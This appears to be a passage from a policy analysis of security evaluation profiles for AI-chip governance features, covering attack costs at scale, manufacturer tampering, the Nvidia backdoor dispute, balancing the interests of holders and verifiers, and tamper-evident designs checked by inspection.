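A laboratory judges how hard it is to break a chip, but a verifier usually cares about large numbers of chips. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. If finding an attack costs *F* and repeating it costs *c* per chip, then defeating *N* chips costs:

*F* + *c* × *N*

The figures in the next table are invented, but they show why the two questions can have different answers.

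| Attack | Cost to find | Cost per chip | Total for one chip | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a firmware flaw | $10 million | $1 | $10 million | $10.01 million |
| Extract each key at a workbench | $1 million | $3,000 | $1.003 million | $31 million |
| Edit the circuits of each chip | $10 million | $200,000 | $10.2 million | $2.01 billion |

The workbench attack is the cheapest way to defeat one chip, but above about 3,000 chips the firmware flaw is cheaper. A secret project with $1 billion could afford either attack on 10,000 chips, but not circuit editing. The smuggling estimate implies a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so editing a chip for $200,000 would cost at least four times as much as buying another one. A state that couldn't buy enough chips at any price might still pay for circuit editing.

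Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale even for states, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. This is right about attacks that the attacker has to repeat on every chip. But a state could take a few chips apart, read their firmware and find a flaw that it can exploit on all the others with software alone.

A profile could address this with a requirement on the cost of defeating each further chip. It could read, "No known attack lets a holder who has already defeated 100 chips defeat another for less than a stated sum, counting labour, equipment and destroyed chips." An author might set the sum at twice the chip's market price. Evaluators already estimate the effort of repeating an attack, so they would mainly have to report it separately, in money. They would also have to allow for practice and automation, for instance by attacking ten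 samples in a row and reporting how long the tenth took.

ENISA assumes that whoever invents an attack will share instructions for it, and calls this the worst case because rival criminals may not share them. But a state agency could easily write the instructions once and send them to every data centre in the country.

Petrie's licensing design tries to make each additional chip expensive to attack, since the holder has to disable most of the thousands of blocks on it. The smallest features of the newest chips are finer than common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Petrie would also put security transistors right next to the essential ones, so that a careless edit might break the chip, and would randomise the timing of checks so that a single glitch couldn't affect all the blocks. But Ansari points out that nobody has manufactured this design or tested it against physical attacks, so the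 cost of attacking each chip is unknown.

### When the buyer suspects the maker

In a secure chip evaluation, the laboratory audits the maker's sites, and the profile assumes careful handling after delivery. Both rely on the maker wanting the chip to be secure. A treaty partner may suspect that the maker, or its government, does not. The maker also writes the design documents, supplies the samples and pays the laboratory, so a dishonest maker would control most of the evidence.

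Ansari takes hidden changes during manufacture more seriously than any other state attack, because one change can affect a whole production run. Such a change could free chips from a licensing scheme or let a foreign government stop them from working.

Petrie suggests auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of finished chips. Suppose a maker produces a million chips and secretly alters 10,000 of them. If inspectors image 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of including an altered one. The inspection would destroy chips worth $11 million to $15 million at the prices implied by the smuggling estimate.

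Who picks the sample also matters. If the maker altered only the 5,000 chips going to one country, a sample of 300 chips from worldwide production would include at least one of them about 78% of the time. That country could have a better chance of finding the change by imaging a single chip from its own delivery, if the image is good enough to show it.

Inspectors also need a trustworthy layout to compare the images with, and accelerator makers keep their layouts secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* avoids part of this problem by putting the governance function in a separate open-source processor, with a supply chain that all parties can monitor to their satisfaction. Inspectors could compare that entire processor with its published design. If the governance function were instead in blocks scattered through the accelerator, inspectors would have to see enough of the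 accelerator's layout to be sure that no path bypasses the blocks.

The Common Criteria standard lets the author of a profile add new assurance requirements, such as "An evaluator appointed by the buyer's government selects chips after delivery and compares them with the evaluated design." Two laboratories from rival countries could also carry out the evaluation together. Neither arrangement would work for export controls, because the United States is very unlikely to give Chinese evaluators the layout of chips it won't sell to China. Under a treaty, the parties could probably agree to share the design of a small, separate processor, but not the accelerator's.

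### The back door dispute

China's internet regulator has already accused Nvidia of building in such controls. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the regulator summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Tang's account includes no technical evidence for the accusation, and Nvidia denied having any back doors. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025) reports that the regulator also asked for supporting documents and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips.

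Nvidia itself opposes such features. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company accepts optional software that the user controls, but not a switch wired into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the same chips run in American and allied government, military and critical infrastructure systems. An attacker who broke the location function might learn where those chips are, and one who broke a disabling function could endanger lives if the systems had no backup.

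Both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access feature, and the chip was never widely adopted.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that a timed location check is quite different from the Clipper chip, which used new hardware and secret algorithms to give the government access to private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check needs only a software update under the owner's control and cannot read workloads or slow the chip. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

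This argument works well for timed replies, because someone who takes over a function that only signs random numbers gains little. It doesn't work for licensing, where the purpose is to stop the chip. The fund also overstates the bill in saying that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the bill simply doesn't require them.

Owner control also has a drawback, since a dishonest owner would use it to cheat. The draft location profile suggests a compromise in which the owner can block a challenge but can't forge the reply, and the verifier investigates when no reply arrives. This keeps the owner in control of the machine and still alerts the verifier to a possible problem.

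In the same statement, NVIDIA says product security should rest on rigorous internal testing, independent validation and global cybersecurity standards. Evaluating a governance feature against a published profile would provide the last two. It wouldn't satisfy a regulator who distrusted the laboratory, but it would give that regulator specific claims to test on its own samples.

### Protecting the holder and the verifier together

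A profile can protect two parties from each other, as the smart meter gateway profile does with consumers and the companies that receive their readings. A governance profile would likewise need two sets of assets. The verifier values the keys, replies, counts and allowances, while the holder values confidential workloads, correct results and chips that keep running.

Petrie lists three abuses that the security blocks must not allow: blocking legitimate use, secretly sending out data and manipulating computations. The earlier drafts cover data leaks and outsiders' attacks on availability. The entries below, also an original draft, add threats from the manufacturer, the verifier and the licensing authority.

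| Threat to the holder | Draft objective |
|---|---|
| T.Update: the maker, or a government that can instruct it, signs firmware that gives the feature new powers | O.Update: accept governance firmware only if the maker and an independent reviewer have both signed it |
| T.Alter: someone uses the feature to change the holder's results | O.ReadOnly: give the feature no means of changing the holder's data or calculations |
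| T.Trigger: someone sets off the tamper response from a distance | O.Local: let only sensors inside the enclosure set it off |
| T.Refuse: the authority withholds licences from a lawful holder for political or commercial gain | OE.Quorum: divide the power to license among parties with different interests |

O.Local follows *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

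The two parties' objectives conflict over firmware updates, because the verifier wants to close a flaw within days and the holder wants time to examine new code. The flexHEG proposal suggests that the processor could block the chip if no update has arrived for, say, three months. This would keep chips up to date, but whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by refusing to sign new ones. A location check with compulsory updates would therefore also be a licensing scheme. A profile author could avoid this by letting the chip keep working on old firmware while the verifier stops accepting its reports.

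T.Refuse is harder to counter, because a chip can't distinguish an unfair refusal from a fair one. If any three of five governments could issue a licence, one or two of them couldn't stop the chips by refusing, but any three could. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of states and can't disable their facilities remotely. Ansari expects countries to reject any design that concentrates this power in a single state or entity, whatever its technical merit.

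The flexHEG proposal lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible basic rules. A profile could use this idea to guarantee each chip a small amount of computing without a licence. This would leave smugglers with some usable computing, as would RAND's scheme, which slows an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it.

A protection profile can record such a compromise, but the format provides no method for choosing one. The profile's rationale has to show that every threat is addressed, but it doesn't rank the holder's objectives against the verifier's. The holder and the verifier have to agree on the numbers before a laboratory can test them.

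### Evidence of tampering instead of resistance

Ansari proposes a lower standard for chips that a state might attack. The chip need not withstand every attack, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari's model is the IAEA, which relies on records, inspections and surveillance to detect cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for enclosures that even a state can't defeat, partly because it's extremely hard to find inspectors whom all the major powers trust.

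The choice therefore depends on whether it is easier to agree on inspectors or to build hardware that resists a state. At present inspectors look easier. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now and flexHEG as still needing research. The following draft expresses the proposal as objectives:

| Objective | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| O.Evidence | A physical attack that exposes the identity key, or lets the accelerator work outside the governance function, leaves a mark that a trained inspector can find within 30 minutes. A holder with high attack potential can't hide the mark before the next inspection. |
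| OE.Inspect | Inspectors chosen by the verifier examine at least 30 randomly selected chips at each site every 90 days, and may take some away for laboratory analysis. |
| OE.Missing | The verifier treats any chip that the holder can't produce as an unlocked chip. |

FPT_PHP.1, a requirement already in the standard's catalogue, suits the chip because it covers passive detection of physical attack. The laboratory would try to open the enclosure without leaving a mark, or to repair or counterfeit the seal afterwards. Resistance still matters, but the holder has only 90 days between inspections to tamper with a chip and hide the evidence. A state could practise on its own chips for years beforehand, so the inspection interval limits only the time it has to repeat an attack it has already developed.

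Random inspection suits a verifier who worries about tampering with large numbers of chips. If a holder has tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 chips at a site, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the holder has tampered with only 100, the chance is about 3%.

Software attacks may leave no mark, so the profile would still need to require full resistance to them. Tamper evidence is also useless if the chips are gone. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler obtained 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Under OE.Missing, inspectors would discover the loss at their next visit, but by then the chips would be in use elsewhere. The openly hostile state in Petrie's second model would not care whether it left marks.

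O.Evidence therefore suits a state that admits inspectors and would lose something if they caught it cheating. If nobody will be able to inspect the chips, the profile has to require resistance. An author could offer the two as alternative packages, but a state that chose the evidence package might later expel the inspectors, leaving its chips with only the protection already built into them. A verifier who expects this should require resistance from the start, or combine the evidence package with licences that expire soon after inspections stop.
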